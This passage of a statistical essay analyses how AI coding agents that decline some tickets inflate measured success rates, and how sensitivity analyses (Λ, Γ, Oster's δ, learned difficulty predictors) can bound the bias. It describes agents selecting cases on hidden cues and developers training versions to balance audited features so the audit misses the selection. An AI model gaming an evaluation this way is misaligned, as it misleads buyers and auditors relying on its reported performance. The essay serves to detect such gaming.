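For the first agent this is 82.5% minus 0.4 times the gap. The claim of at least 75% therefore fails once the gap exceeds 7.5/0.4, or 18.75 percentage points. The true gap averages 37.5 points (25 for short tickets and 50 for long ones), twice that threshold.

The break-even gap depends heavily on the attempt rate. If the agent had attempted 90% of the tickets with the same reweighted rate, the gap would have to exceed 75 points to overturn the claim. The second agent, with a reweighted rate of 70%, has a break-even gap of −12.5 points, so it meets the requirement only if its declined tickets were easier than the attempted ones by at least 12.5 points.

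Sampling error lowers the break-even value. The first agent's reweighted rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the buyer wants the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay above 75%, the claim holds only for gaps of up to about 11 points.

In a general method by Rambachan and colleagues, the analyst sets a lower and an upper limit on this gap for each combination of covariates, and the method returns the range of performance consistent with the data and those limits. Setting both limits to zero is equivalent to the missing-at-random assumption, and removing them gives the worst-case interval. In one version the limits are ratios. For example, the analyst might assume that declined cases would fail at most twice as often as attempted ones.

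They applied the ratio version to 372,346 personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. The researchers built a score that predicts default and measured its mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. They assumed that applicants without loans were at least as likely to default as borrowers with the same recorded characteristics, and varied how much more likely they might be. If the two groups were equally likely to default, the error was 0.143. If applicants without loans could be up to twice as likely to default, the error was between 0.138 and 0.182.

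The score also looked less accurate for poorer applicants, with an error of 0.169 for those with incomes below the median and 0.136 for those above it. The ranges of possible error for the two groups began to overlap when the ratio reached 1.69, so anyone who wants to dismiss the difference must argue that applicants without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. The researchers leave that judgement to people who know the setting. If a bank funded only the safest third of applicants, allowing for a ratio of 2 when building the score would change the decision on 10.1% of applications.

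For the tickets, the claim no longer holds if declined tickets would have failed more than 2.07 times as often as attempted ones of the same length, which is the break-even ratio for failures. If the auditor uses successes instead, the claim no longer holds if declined tickets would have succeeded less than 77% as often. Both ratios describe an average gap of 18.75 points, but they divide it differently between short and long tickets. A reader needs to know which outcome a ratio refers to, because a factor of 1.3 overturns this claim only if it applies to successes.

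### Limiting the odds of being attempted

Statisticians more often put the limit on the choice of cases than on the results. The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan, in *A Distributional Approach for Causal Inference Using Propensity Scores*, introduced in 2006, does this with odds. The odds of being attempted are the chance that the system attempts a case divided by the chance that it declines it. The first agent attempts 60% of short tickets, so the odds for a short ticket are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The model supposes that some hidden variable also affects the choice, and limits how far it can move the odds:

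1/Λ ≤ (odds given the covariates and the hidden variable) / (odds given the covariates alone) ≤ Λ.

If Λ is 1, the hidden variable has no effect and outcomes are missing at random. If Λ is 2, it can at most double or halve the odds.

The hidden variable can be the eventual outcome itself, meaning whether the system would succeed on the case if it tried. Bayes' rule, which *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) also uses to rewrite the model, then turns the ratio of odds into something easier to judge:

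(share of attempted cases with that outcome) / (share of declined cases with that outcome).

Among short tickets, 90% of those attempted succeed and 65% of those declined would if attempted, a ratio of 1.38. The failure rates are 10% and 35%, a ratio of 1/3.5. The ratio further from 1 determines Λ, so short tickets need Λ = 3.5. For long tickets, the success rates are 75% and 25% and the failure rates are 25% and 75%, so Λ = 3.

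An auditor who doesn't know these values can calculate the range of full-set rates for any Λ. At Λ = 2, the declined short tickets could fail at most 20% of the time and the declined long ones at most 50%. That leaves at least 260 fixes among the 400 declined tickets, for a full-set rate of at least 75.5%.

| Λ, stated for the outcome | Lowest full-set rate | Highest full-set rate |
|---|---|---|
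| 1 | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| 1.5 | 79.0% | 84.8% |
| 2 | 75.5% | 86.0% |
| 2.07 | 75.0% | 86.1% |
| 3 | 68.5% | 87.2% |
| 3.5 | 66.8% | 87.5% |
| No limit | 49.5% | 89.5% |

The claim holds for Λ up to 2.07. This threshold equals the break-even ratio of failure rates because, at these values of Λ, the limit on failures is stricter than the limit on successes.

When a system chooses more than once, an auditor could set a separate Λ for each decision, as *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects*, a study of victimization and offending, does for two successive decisions. If an agent first decides whether to open a ticket and later whether to abandon it, the auditor would probably allow a larger Λ for the second decision, because the agent knows more by then.

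### What counts as the hidden variable

Λ means something quite different if the hidden variable is something the system reads. Suppose it is the full input, Z. The agent attempts every ticket that has a log, so the odds of an attempt on those tickets are infinite. No finite Λ is then large enough, although 3.5 was enough when the hidden variable was the outcome.

If the agent declined one in a hundred of the tickets with logs and attempted a few more without them, the odds of it attempting a ticket with a log would be 99 to 1, and Λ would be 66. The agent's choices and the error in the audit would be almost the same as before. For short tickets, the value stated for the outcome would fall only from 3.5 to 3.4.

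The full-input version can also be infinite when there is no hidden selection. If an agent attempts only tickets with even reference numbers, its choice is certain given the full input, so Λ is infinite. But even and odd tickets are equally hard, so Λ for the outcome is 1 and the reweighted rate is correct. The full-input version is infinite for any system that follows a fixed rule, because it measures how predictable the choices are, which need not be related to how much easier the attempted cases were.

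*Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in medical data and uses the error that hidden selection caused to estimate how strong the selection must have been. With enough data, the estimate reaches the true strength if the hidden variable is the outcome itself. If the hidden variable is unrelated to the outcome, the estimate falls to 1, however strongly that variable affected who was treated.

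A limit that holds for the full input also holds for the outcome, because the ratio for an outcome is an average of the ratios for the inputs that lead to it, but the reverse is not true. Zhao and colleagues suggest imagining a hidden variable that sums up everything unmeasured, to make the model easier to understand, but they do their calculations with the outcome. An auditor who follows them should also choose Λ based on the outcome. Asking whether declined tickets could fail twice as often as attempted ones is more useful than asking whether the agent could favor tickets with a certain feature by a factor of two.

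### Two other measures

Rosenbaum's Γ limits the ratio between the odds of being attempted for two cases with the same covariates. It is convenient for studies that match similar cases in pairs. Tan (2022), in *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding*, shows that Λ limits how far the odds can be from the average in a stratum, while Γ limits how far apart the highest and lowest odds can be. If the hidden variable is the outcome, Γ compares the odds for tickets the agent would fix with the odds for those it would not.

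| Measure | Break-even | True value, short tickets | True value, long tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 18.75 points | 25 points | 50 points |
| Λ | 2.07 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Γ | 2.83 | 4.8 | 9 |

Hidden selection is slightly stronger among short tickets when measured by Λ, but almost twice as strong among long tickets when measured by Γ. An auditor therefore shouldn't use a value justified for one measure as the value for another.

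Both Λ and Γ must cover the most extreme case. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) notes that a single covariate value can therefore determine the parameter, which critics find too pessimistic, and limits the average departure instead. Suppose the agent selected very strongly, with a Λ of 20, among a few tickets in a rare programming language. If the auditor used 20 for every ticket, the lowest possible full-set rate would be about 51%, little better than the worst case. The auditor can avoid this by setting a separate Λ for each stratum, but must then justify more values.

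For a linear regression that estimates the effect of a treatment on an outcome, Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value (2020) is the share of the remaining variation in each that a hidden variable would have to explain to remove the estimated effect. It does not transfer directly to a case-mix audit, which estimates a success rate rather than an effect and has no outcomes for declined cases. But the auditor could calculate both shares for a cue once it was recorded. Among tickets of the same length, the presence of a log explains 67% of the variation in which ones the agent attempts. It explains 14% of the variation in success on short tickets and 36% on long ones.

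### Choosing a value the data do not reveal

The auditor can calculate a break-even value from the trial, but not the true value, because the records would look the same if Λ were 1, 3.5 or 50. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, make the same point about regression. The assumptions behind different sensitivity parameters are usually impossible to refute, and the data cannot even rule out that there is no hidden selection. (Economists often set the parameter by comparison with visible selection, which raises problems of its own.)

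Results from past forced attempts are the most direct justification. Suppose that last year the buyer made the agent attempt a random 50 of the long tickets it had declined, and it fixed 13. If it fixed 75% of the long tickets it chose, the gap was 49 points and Λ was about 3. The buyer could use those values this year if the agent and the tickets had not changed. But a new version might notice more cues or have a different threshold for declining, so the old values are evidence that strong selection is possible but may not be an upper limit on it.

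De Bartolomeis and colleagues show how an experiment can reveal that hidden selection is stronger than assumed. They used data from the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone replacement therapy both in a randomized trial and by observing women who had chosen for themselves whether to take it. The therapy appeared to protect against heart disease and stroke in the observational data, but the trial suggested the opposite. They calculated the range of effects that the observational data allowed at each Λ, and increased Λ until the range agreed with the trial, allowing for sampling error. The Λ at which this happened is a minimum for the true strength of the hidden selection.

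For heart disease, the minimum was 1.22, and the break-even value, the Λ large enough to overturn the observational finding, was 1.16. For stroke, the values were 1.21 and 1.17. A major hidden factor was how long women had been taking hormones. Among women who had not used them before, the minimum for heart disease fell to 1.01, just below the break-even value of 1.02, but the minimum for stroke stayed above break-even. The method assumes that the treatment has the same effect in both groups for women with the same recorded characteristics, and it cannot bound hidden selection among women unlike those in the trial. Similarly, forced attempts on short tickets alone would not bound hidden selection among long ones.

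An auditor who has no forced attempts from this agent might borrow a value of Λ from other systems. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the gap between the questions four language models answered and those they declined was roughly 7.5 to 12.7 points, and Λ was roughly 1.2 to 1.5. For Google's repair filter, the gap was 12.6 points and Λ was about 2.5. These figures include any selection on features an auditor could have recorded.

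Borrowing the largest gap, 12.7 points, would put the first agent's full-set rate at 77.4% or more. That would appear to meet the requirement, though not by enough to exclude chance, and 77.4% is nearly 10 points above the true rate. Borrowing the largest Λ instead would give a minimum of 72%, so the buyer could not accept the claim. The gap and Λ lead to different conclusions because the filter's success rates were very low. A fall from 21% to 8% is a modest gap but a large ratio. The ticket data don't show which of the two would carry over between systems.

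Another system's results on the same tickets are more informative when used as a substitute outcome. Rambachan and colleagues derive limits on the gap by assuming that the substitute matches the true outcome equally often among attempted and declined cases. Suppose an older agent has attempted all 1,000 tickets. The two agents had the same result on 85% of the tickets they both attempted, and the older agent fixed 40% of those the new agent declined. If they would also agree on 85% of the declined tickets, the new agent would have fixed between 25% and 55% of them. Its fix rate across all 1,000 tickets would then be at most 71.5%, and the buyer could reject the claim without choosing Λ. But this conclusion depends on the assumed agreement. If the agents would agree on only 75% of the declined tickets, the limit rises to 75.5%, and the claim might be true.

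### Why values from human decisions may be too small

Published values mostly come from studies of choices made by people, so they may be a poor guide for auditing an AI system. The bank study considered ratios from 1 to 3, and in the hormone study values near 1.2 were enough to overturn the finding. Rambachan and colleagues warn that it is hard to reason about how hidden factors affected past human decisions, partly because several people may be involved. In their data, the bank had to offer a loan and the applicant had to accept it.

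When several people choose cases in different ways, their choices partly cancel out. Suppose programmers decided which tickets to attempt, with half of them favouring tickets with logs exactly as the agent does and the rest attempting 60% of tickets at random. Overall, they would attempt 80% of tickets with logs and 40% of those without. If the chances of success were the same as before, Λ for the outcome would be 1.8 for short tickets and 1.7 for long ones, compared with 3.5 and 3 for the agent. Logs are equally informative in both cases, but Λ is higher for the agent because it applies the same rule to every ticket.

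An AI system may also read more of each case than a person has time to read. A manager sorting tickets may look only at the title and the first few lines, while the agent can search the whole repository. If the extra reading helps the agent predict which cases it will get right, and it declines the others, the gap grows. A system that could predict this exactly would have an infinite Λ even for the outcome.

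Human selection is not always weaker, because people sometimes know things that are missing from the full input, such as which parts of the code a colleague is about to replace. The four language models also selected fairly weakly, with values no higher than those in the bank study. A strict cut-off on GPT-4o's confidence would have produced a larger value. An auditor who takes 1.5 from these models, or 2 from the bank study, would accept the first agent if sampling error were ignored. Even the bank study's highest value, 3, gives a minimum of 68.5%, above the agent's true rate of 67.5%.

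## Why hidden selection cannot be inferred from visible selection

An auditor without forced attempts still needs a value for the strength of hidden selection. Economists often get one by measuring how strongly people selected on the recorded covariates and assuming that selection on everything else was about as strong. The coding agent in the ticket trial attempted the same share of short and long tickets, so this method gives a selection gain of zero, but the true gain was 15 percentage points.

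### Recorded covariates as a random draw

The reasoning comes from *Selection on Observed and Unobserved Variables* (Altonji, Elder and Taber, 2005), which examined whether Catholic high schools in the United States get better results than public ones. Pupils at Catholic high schools graduate more often, but they also tend to come from richer and better-educated families, which may differ in ways that no survey recorded. The study concentrated on pupils who had attended a Catholic school in eighth grade, at about 13, because within this group those who went on to Catholic and public high schools were more alike. After adjustment for many recorded traits, going to a Catholic high school appeared to raise the graduation rate by 8 percentage points and the rate of attendance at a four-year college by 15.

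They then asked how far these figures would fall if selection on the unrecorded traits had been as strong as selection on the recorded ones. Equal selection means, roughly, that the part of the outcome related to recorded traits and the part related to unrecorded traits have the same relationship with going to a Catholic school. Three assumptions are enough to justify it:

- The recorded traits are a random draw from all the traits that affect the outcome.
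- There are many traits, both recorded and unrecorded, and no single one dominates.
- The recorded and unrecorded traits may be related, but only in a restricted way. (This is weaker than the usual assumption that they are uncorrelated.)

The random draw is more plausible than it sounds, because large surveys serve many researchers and funders on a limited budget. Their questions are a compromise rather than a list chosen to remove bias from one study. Altonji and colleagues still say the assumption is "not to be taken literally". They expected hidden selection to be weaker than visible selection, partly because they had deliberately included traits known to matter, and partly because events after eighth grade can affect graduation but not the earlier choice of school.

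Equal selection was therefore their pessimistic case. Under it, the effect on graduation fell from 8 points to 5, with a margin of error that included zero, and the effect on college attendance fell from 15 points to 2 or 3. They also calculated that hidden selection would have to be 3.55 times as strong as visible selection to explain the whole graduation effect, and 1.43 times as strong to explain the whole college effect. They considered both unlikely.

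### Oster's ratio and the correction

Researchers often estimate an effect with and without the recorded covariates, and are reassured if the estimate barely changes. Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, notes that a stable estimate is informative only if selection on the recorded covariates is informative about selection on the rest. Even then, a small change can mislead. Suppose education has no effect on wages, but two components of ability affect both. If a researcher records only the component that varies little between people, adding it will hardly change the estimate, and most of the spurious effect will remain. Oster therefore also accounts for how much the added covariates help explain the outcome.

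Her method can compare two agents on the tickets they attempted. Let T be 1 for one agent's attempts and 0 for the other's. Let V be the part of success that the recorded covariates predict, and H the part that depends on unrecorded cues. The ratio of hidden to visible selection is

δ = [Cov(T, H)/Var(H)] / [Cov(T, V)/Var(V)].

If δ is 0, there is no hidden selection, and if δ is 1, selection is equal. Like Altonji and colleagues, Oster suggests 1 as an upper limit. For a given δ, the difference between the agents after correction for hidden selection is approximately

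D₁ − δ × (D₀ − D₁) × (Rmax − R₁)/(R₁ − R₀).

D₀ is the difference in success rates before any adjustment, and D₁ is the difference after adjusting for the recorded covariates, so D₀ − D₁ is how far the estimate moved. R₀ and R₁ are the shares of the variation in success that the regression explains without and with those covariates. Rmax is the share it would explain if it also included every unrecorded cue. The final fraction compares the share that the unrecorded cues would add with the share that the recorded covariates add.

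Nobody can calculate Rmax from the data. Altonji and colleagues in effect set it to 1, which assumes that success would be perfectly predictable. Oster proposes 1.3 × R₁, because at least 90% of a sample of results from randomized studies survived the correction at that value.

She also tested the method on survey data about education and wages, constructed so that she knew the true effect. When she left out different combinations of covariates, her range contained the true effect in 89% of cases, compared with 62% for ordinary confidence intervals that adjusted only for the remaining covariates. This is good evidence that the method works when its main assumption holds, but she randomly chose which covariates to leave out, so the test could not show what happens when the assumption fails.

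### A correction of zero

An equally able agent that attempts 60% of the tickets at random is expected to fix 80% of its short tickets and 55% of its long ones, or 67.5% overall. The first agent fixes 82.5%, so D₀ is 15 points, all of it due to selection.

Half of each agent's attempts are on short tickets. The first agent leads by 10 points on short tickets and 20 on long ones, so D₁, its average lead after adjusting for ticket length, is also 15 points. Since D₀ − D₁ is zero, the correction is zero for any finite δ.

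Accounting for how well length explains success doesn't help. Adding length raises the explained share of the variation from 3.0% to 8.3%. The final fraction in the formula is about 0.5 if Rmax is 1.3 × R₁ and about 17 if Rmax is 1, but the formula multiplies it by zero in both cases. Oster's exact formula, which requires solving a cubic equation, also gives a correction of zero here, because length does not predict which agent attempted a ticket.

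The second agent, which avoided long tickets, shows the opposite error. If it selected by length alone, an equally able agent choosing at random would fix 70% of its tickets, against the second agent's 76.7%. Adding length removes this lead entirely, which is correct. At δ = 1, the formula then subtracts more:

| Lead over an equally able random agent | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before adding length | 15 points | 6.7 points |
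| After adding length | 15 points | 0 |
| Corrected, δ = 1 and Rmax = 1.3 × R₁ | 15 points | −2.1 points |
| Corrected, δ = 1 and Rmax = 1 | 15 points | −27.6 points |
| True difference in ability | 0 | 0 |

The method penalizes the agent whose selection was visible and makes no correction for the agent whose selection was hidden.

The first agent's attempts had the same mix of lengths as the random agent's, so Cov(T, V) is zero, which makes the denominator of δ zero. But 83% of its attempts were on tickets with logs, compared with 50% for the random agent, so Cov(T, H) is positive and δ is infinite, which is more than any benchmark for δ can allow for. An auditor who instead calculated the δ needed to explain away the 15-point lead would find that no finite value was enough. By the standard that made 3.55 reassuring in the Catholic school study, the lead would look beyond doubt.

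Oster warns that adding covariates can leave an estimate "completely unchanged" even when it is badly biased. In her example, though, the recorded covariates predict the treatment, and two effects on the estimate happen to cancel out. When the recorded covariates are unrelated to the treatment, her formulas imply no bias. This result assumes that δ, the ratio of hidden to visible selection, is finite, which may not be true for a selector that keeps the recorded features balanced.

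Real data would rarely balance exactly, but small imbalances make the correction erratic rather than useful, because chance decides its direction. If the first agent attempted 303 short tickets and 297 long ones, controlling for length would move the estimate by only about 0.1 points. With Rmax and δ both set to 1, the formula would reduce the lead by about 1.7 points. If the two counts were reversed, it would increase the lead by about the same amount.

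### When the system responds to the list

The ticket trial has only one recorded covariate and one powerful hidden cue, so it violates the assumption that there are many traits and none dominates. A larger audit might avoid this problem. Suppose 20 independent features of a ticket matter equally for success, and an agent selects equally on all of them, for a total gain of 15 points. The auditor records ten of the features, chosen at random.

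Controlling for the ten recorded features reduces the agent's lead over a random agent to about 7.5 points. The ten unrecorded features matter just as much for success, so the final fraction in Oster's formula is about 1. With δ = 1, the correction removes the rest of the lead, correctly leaving a difference of about zero.

The developer then learns which ten features the auditor records and trains a new version that keeps them balanced. This version selects only on the other ten and leads a random agent by about 7.5 points. Adding the recorded features no longer changes the estimate, so the correction is zero and the full 7.5-point lead remains. If the new version also selects more strongly on the other ten, the lead can return to 15 points, and the correction is still zero.

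The auditor drew the same features by the same lottery in both cases, so a lottery alone does not ensure that hidden selection equals visible selection. For the two to be equal, whether a feature is on the auditor's list must be unrelated to how strongly the system selects on it. This stops being true once the system or its developer responds to the list. Recording more features does not solve the problem if the developer learns about those too.

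A developer whose payment depends on passing a case-mix audit has a reason to balance the recorded features, just as private Medicare plans had a reason to change whom they recruited when the payment formula changed. Parents choosing a high school around 1990 had no reason to make their children resemble other pupils on the questions in a national survey. A developer may also end up with hidden selection without deliberately balancing the features, by keeping whichever version has the best reweighted rate.

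Altonji and colleagues' reasons for expecting weaker hidden selection give little assurance here. Much of an agent's success may depend on luck during the repair, which it cannot know when it chooses a ticket. Including that luck in H lowers the numerator of δ, but if the denominator is zero, any hidden selection still makes δ infinite.

### Better ratios with the same premise

*An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (Diegert, Masten and Poirier, 2025, revised 2026) shows that 1 may be the wrong benchmark for δ even if the recorded covariates are a random draw. Its covariate sampling framework takes the full set of relevant covariates as fixed and treats the division into recorded and unrecorded ones as random. Each possible division gives a value of the sensitivity parameter, so researchers can judge a parameter by how its values are distributed over all the divisions.

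Suppose every covariate has the same chance of being recorded, and half of them are. Selection on the recorded and unrecorded halves should then be about equal, apart from chance differences. A good measure of relative selection should therefore approach 1 as the number of covariates grows, a property the researchers call consistency. They also require a measure to move in the right direction when hidden selection becomes stronger relative to visible selection.

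Oster's δ fails the consistency test when the recorded and unrecorded covariates are correlated. Her derivation assumes that V and H are uncorrelated, which is rarely true of real covariates. Long tickets, for instance, may tend to involve more files. The usual solution, residualization, takes the part of the unrecorded covariates that the recorded ones can predict and counts it as recorded. Oster notes that her results then hold for some value of δ, but Diegert and colleagues prove that this value can approach any number, even under equal selection.

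Suppose there are many covariates with equal variance that partly reflect a common factor, such as the size of the code repository. Half of them have an effect of 3 on selection and 1 on success, and the other half have effects of 1 and 3. If a random half of all the covariates is recorded, δ settles at about 0.78 rather than the benchmark of 1. This is because residualization attributes nearly all of the common factor to the recorded covariates, even though they are no more important than the others.

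Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, found another problem with δ. When the recorded covariates are related to the treatment, the cubic equation can have several solutions for the same δ, all of which fit the data. In a study of social capital and the rise of the Nazi party, reducing one estimated effect to zero required a δ of −32, which would normally suggest a very robust result. Yet a δ of 0.586 could make the effect negative. Masten and Poirier prove that a δ of 1 or less can reverse the sign unless the researcher also limits the size of the bias. Corrections at exactly δ = 1, the value most researchers use, can also differ greatly from those at values very close to it.

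Two alternatives pass both of Diegert and colleagues' tests. One uses a regression that predicts the treatment from all covariates, recorded and unrecorded, and divides the standard deviation of the unrecorded covariates' contribution by that of the recorded covariates. Unlike Oster's δ, this ratio does not depend on residualization, so the two groups can be correlated. The choice of measure can change a study's conclusions. Research on whether life on the American frontier made people more individualistic had used Oster's method to argue that omitted variables did not matter. When Diegert and colleagues applied their ratio to this research, results from questionnaires were often sensitive to omitted variables, while those from elections and property taxes were robust.

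These ratios would be a better choice for an auditor whose covariates were a random draw. But both divide by selection on the recorded covariates, which is zero in the ticket comparison because length does not help predict which agent attempted a ticket. The ratio is therefore infinite again. An auditor who assumed that hidden selection was weaker than visible selection would have to conclude that there was no hidden selection.

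The consistency proof doesn't make the ratios reliable, because it assumes that the recorded features are drawn at random. With the 20 features, the original agent has a ratio of about 1, as the proof predicts. The retrained agent selects only on the ten unrecorded features, so its ratio is infinite. An auditor could replace the random draw with a sampling rule that makes features the system avoids using more likely to be recorded. But to choose that rule, the auditor would need to know how much more the system selects on unrecorded features, which is what the method was supposed to estimate.

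### Where the assumption may still serve

The case for equal selection is strongest when the system does not know which features are audited and nobody has used audit results to train or choose it. Google's repair filter, built to save reviewers' time, may be an example. An auditor might record many ordinary fields from the bug tracker. Like the questions in a large survey, these fields exist for many purposes, so selection on them could be a rough guide to selection on the features the auditor does not record.

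Visible selection can be a poor guide to hidden selection even when the system hasn't been trained against the list. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o's confidence predicted which questions it declined far better than their topic or phrasing did, though nobody had trained it to balance those features. A system that reads the whole case can combine hundreds of small details into one estimate of its chances of success. If it declines mainly on that estimate, one unrecorded cue dominates its choices, and the assumptions behind equal selection fail again.

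An auditor who wants to rely on equal selection should therefore look for evidence that it holds, starting with the development records. These may show whether the developer had the list, whether any training reward depended on the recorded features, and whether audit results influenced the choice between versions.

The auditor can also use the data for a partial check. In one exercise, Diegert and colleagues treat 22 known covariates as the complete set and draw subsets from it. An auditor with 22 coded features could similarly hide 11 at random, use the other 11 to predict how far adding the hidden ones would move the estimate, and repeat this for many random splits. If the predictions are often wrong, the auditor should not use the method to predict the effect of cues that nobody has coded. Success is less informative, because if the system balances all 22 features, the auditor will always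 predict no movement and find none.

In a more demanding check, the auditor compares features that were on the list during development with features coded only after the system is final. Suppose there are 11 of each. If a feature's presence on the original list is unrelated to how strongly the system selects on it, the old features should be no better balanced than the new ones, apart from chance. There are 705,432 ways to divide 22 features into two groups of 11, and the auditor can calculate how many produce a gap in balance at least as large as the real one. If very few do, the system has probably adapted to the original list.

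The old and new features must matter about equally for success, or a gap in balance between them could have an innocent explanation. The auditor can compare how well each group predicts success among the attempted tickets, though selection may have distorted those relationships. Neither group can include a cue that people can't recognize, so both could be equally well balanced while the system selects on such a cue.

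## Adding a learned measure of difficulty to the audit

People can code only the cues they recognize, so an auditor can also train a difficulty predictor on the full input, Z. The predictor estimates the chance that the system will succeed on a case, and the auditor treats that estimate as another recorded covariate. If the predictor learns to use the logs in the ticket trial, the audit can correct for them even though nobody thought to list them.

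### Building the predictor

The auditor starts with training cases whose outcomes are known, preferably cases that the system had no chance to decline. Benchmarks often supply such cases. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) ran 15 language models on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. For each model they trained a separate predictor, called an assessor, on that model's right and wrong answers.

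Each case must then become a list of numbers. Text embeddings are easy to produce, but their individual numbers have no clear meaning. Zhou and colleagues also had a language model rate every question on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning it demands, how much social science it requires and how unusual it is. A written rubric defines the levels of each scale from 0 to "5 and above". They added a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, since a lucky guess can be right on a multiple-choice question. For software, *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes eight simple counts from the text of each issue, including signs of an error message or of steps to reproduce the bug. An auditor who used those counts would have recorded something close to the log.

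Other systems' results can help too. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each problem a difficulty β, and sets

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)).

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimated both numbers for coding agents from public benchmark results. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts a task's difficulty, β, from its features, even if no agent has attempted the task. They treat an agent's ability as the sum of one term for its language model and one for its scaffold, the tools and instructions around the model. This lets them combine benchmarks that tested different agents.

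Fitting can take little compute. Zhou and colleagues took four seconds per model to train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the rated demands. Fine-tuning a language model to do the same job took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

The auditor next tests the predictor on cases it was not trained on. One common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The predictor should also be calibrated, which the AUC does not measure. For example, about 70% of the cases given a 70% chance of success should succeed. The test cases should also resemble those in a real audit. Srinivasan and colleagues tested their predictors only on repositories absent from the training data, because a predictor can otherwise do well by recognizing the repository.

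Finally, the auditor sorts all the tickets, attempted and declined, into bands by score, combines the bands with length, and reweights as before. Only the order of the scores matters for this, and a predictor that overstated every chance by ten points would leave that order unchanged.

### How accurate the predictors are

Zhou and colleagues tested three kinds of assessor under increasingly hard conditions. The figures are AUCs averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate models:

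| Test questions | Rated demands | Text embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

A buyer's own tickets are probably most like a new benchmark, where embeddings did no better than guessing. The rated demands held up best, but they reached only 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail. The shortage will be worse for newer models unless the benchmarks become harder. An earlier study, *100 instances is all you need* (2024), also found that predictions generally got worse on unfamiliar kinds of question, and that every method did poorly on some of them.

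Ge and colleagues report that their combined features gave AUCs of 0.76 to 0.84 for coding agents on new tasks from benchmarks included in training. On two benchmarks left out of training, the best AUCs were 0.70 and 0.74. These figures overstate how useful the predictor would be for auditing a single agent, because they pool many agents and part of the score comes from differences in ability between them. A baseline that used only each agent's average success rate reached 0.66 to 0.73 on the benchmarks included in training.

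Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, studied a single agent on 45,769 tasks, and reached an AUC of 0.86 in predicting whether it would solve a task at least once in several runs. They also tried each group of features alone:

- features of the reference solution, such as how many separate places it edits: 0.85;
- features of the repository, such as its number of files: 0.84;
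- features of the wording, such as ambiguous pronouns: 0.60.

A declined ticket has no reference solution unless somebody has since fixed it, so an auditor may have to wait for programmers to write one before using the best group of features. Repository features are available at once, but they vary little if the buyer has only a few repositories. Their results may also be inflated, because Al-Haque and Johnson split their data by task rather than by repository, which put tasks from the same repository in both the training and the test sets. The wording features measured grammar and ambiguity rather than content, so their poor result does not mean that the text of a ticket is uninformative. When Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the problem statement alone, the AUC was 0.71 to 0.79, though that range again includes differences between agents.

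Srinivasan and colleagues analysed 147,002 runs by four combinations of model and scaffold, and estimated that 71% to 82% of the variation in outcomes lay between tickets rather than between repeated runs on the same ticket. A better predictor of ticket difficulty could therefore explain much of the variation. If an agent opens tickets and then abandons some, the auditor can also use the record of its early work. In the same data, this modestly improved the ranking of runs across tickets but barely helped predict which of several runs on the same ticket would succeed.

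### How much an imperfect predictor leaves

Suppose a predictor marks each ticket in the trial as having a log or not, and is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to anything else. It misses 50 of the 250 short tickets with a log, wrongly marks 50 of the 250 without a log as having one, and marks the other 400 correctly. The agent attempts every ticket that really has a log and 20% of the rest.

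| Tickets | Attempted, with log | Attempted, no log | Expected fixes | Success among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, marked "log" | 200 | 10 | 196.5 | 93.6% |
| Short, marked "no log" | 50 | 40 | 73.5 | 81.7% |
| Long, marked "log" | 200 | 10 | 172.5 | 82.1% |
| Long, marked "no log" | 50 | 40 | 52.5 | 58.3% |

Each row represents 250 of the 1,000 tickets, so the auditor weights the four success rates equally and gets 78.9%. The audit without the predictor gave 82.5%, and the true rate is 67.5%. A predictor that is right four times in five removed less than a quarter of the error.

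The correction is small because the agent also selects among tickets with the same mark. Only 20% of the tickets marked "no log" actually have one, but they make up 50 of the 90 tickets with that mark that the agent attempts in each length group.

The same calculation for other levels of accuracy gives:

| Marks that are correct | AUC for success | Reweighted rate | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
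| 50% (guessing) | 0.64 | 82.5% | 15.0 points |
| 80% | 0.73 | 78.9% | 11.4 points |
| 90% | 0.78 | 75.0% | 7.5 points |
| 95% | 0.80 | 72.0% | 4.5 points |
| 100% | 0.83 | 67.5% | 0 |

The buyer requires 75%, so the audit rejects the agent only if the predictor is right more than 90% of the time. It is hard to tell from the AUC whether the predictor is that accurate. The AUC measures how well the ticket's length and the mark together predict the outcome of an attempt, and even perfect marks raise it only to 0.83, because chance decides many outcomes. At an AUC of 0.73, which is close to the published results for new benchmarks, three-quarters of the error remains in this example.

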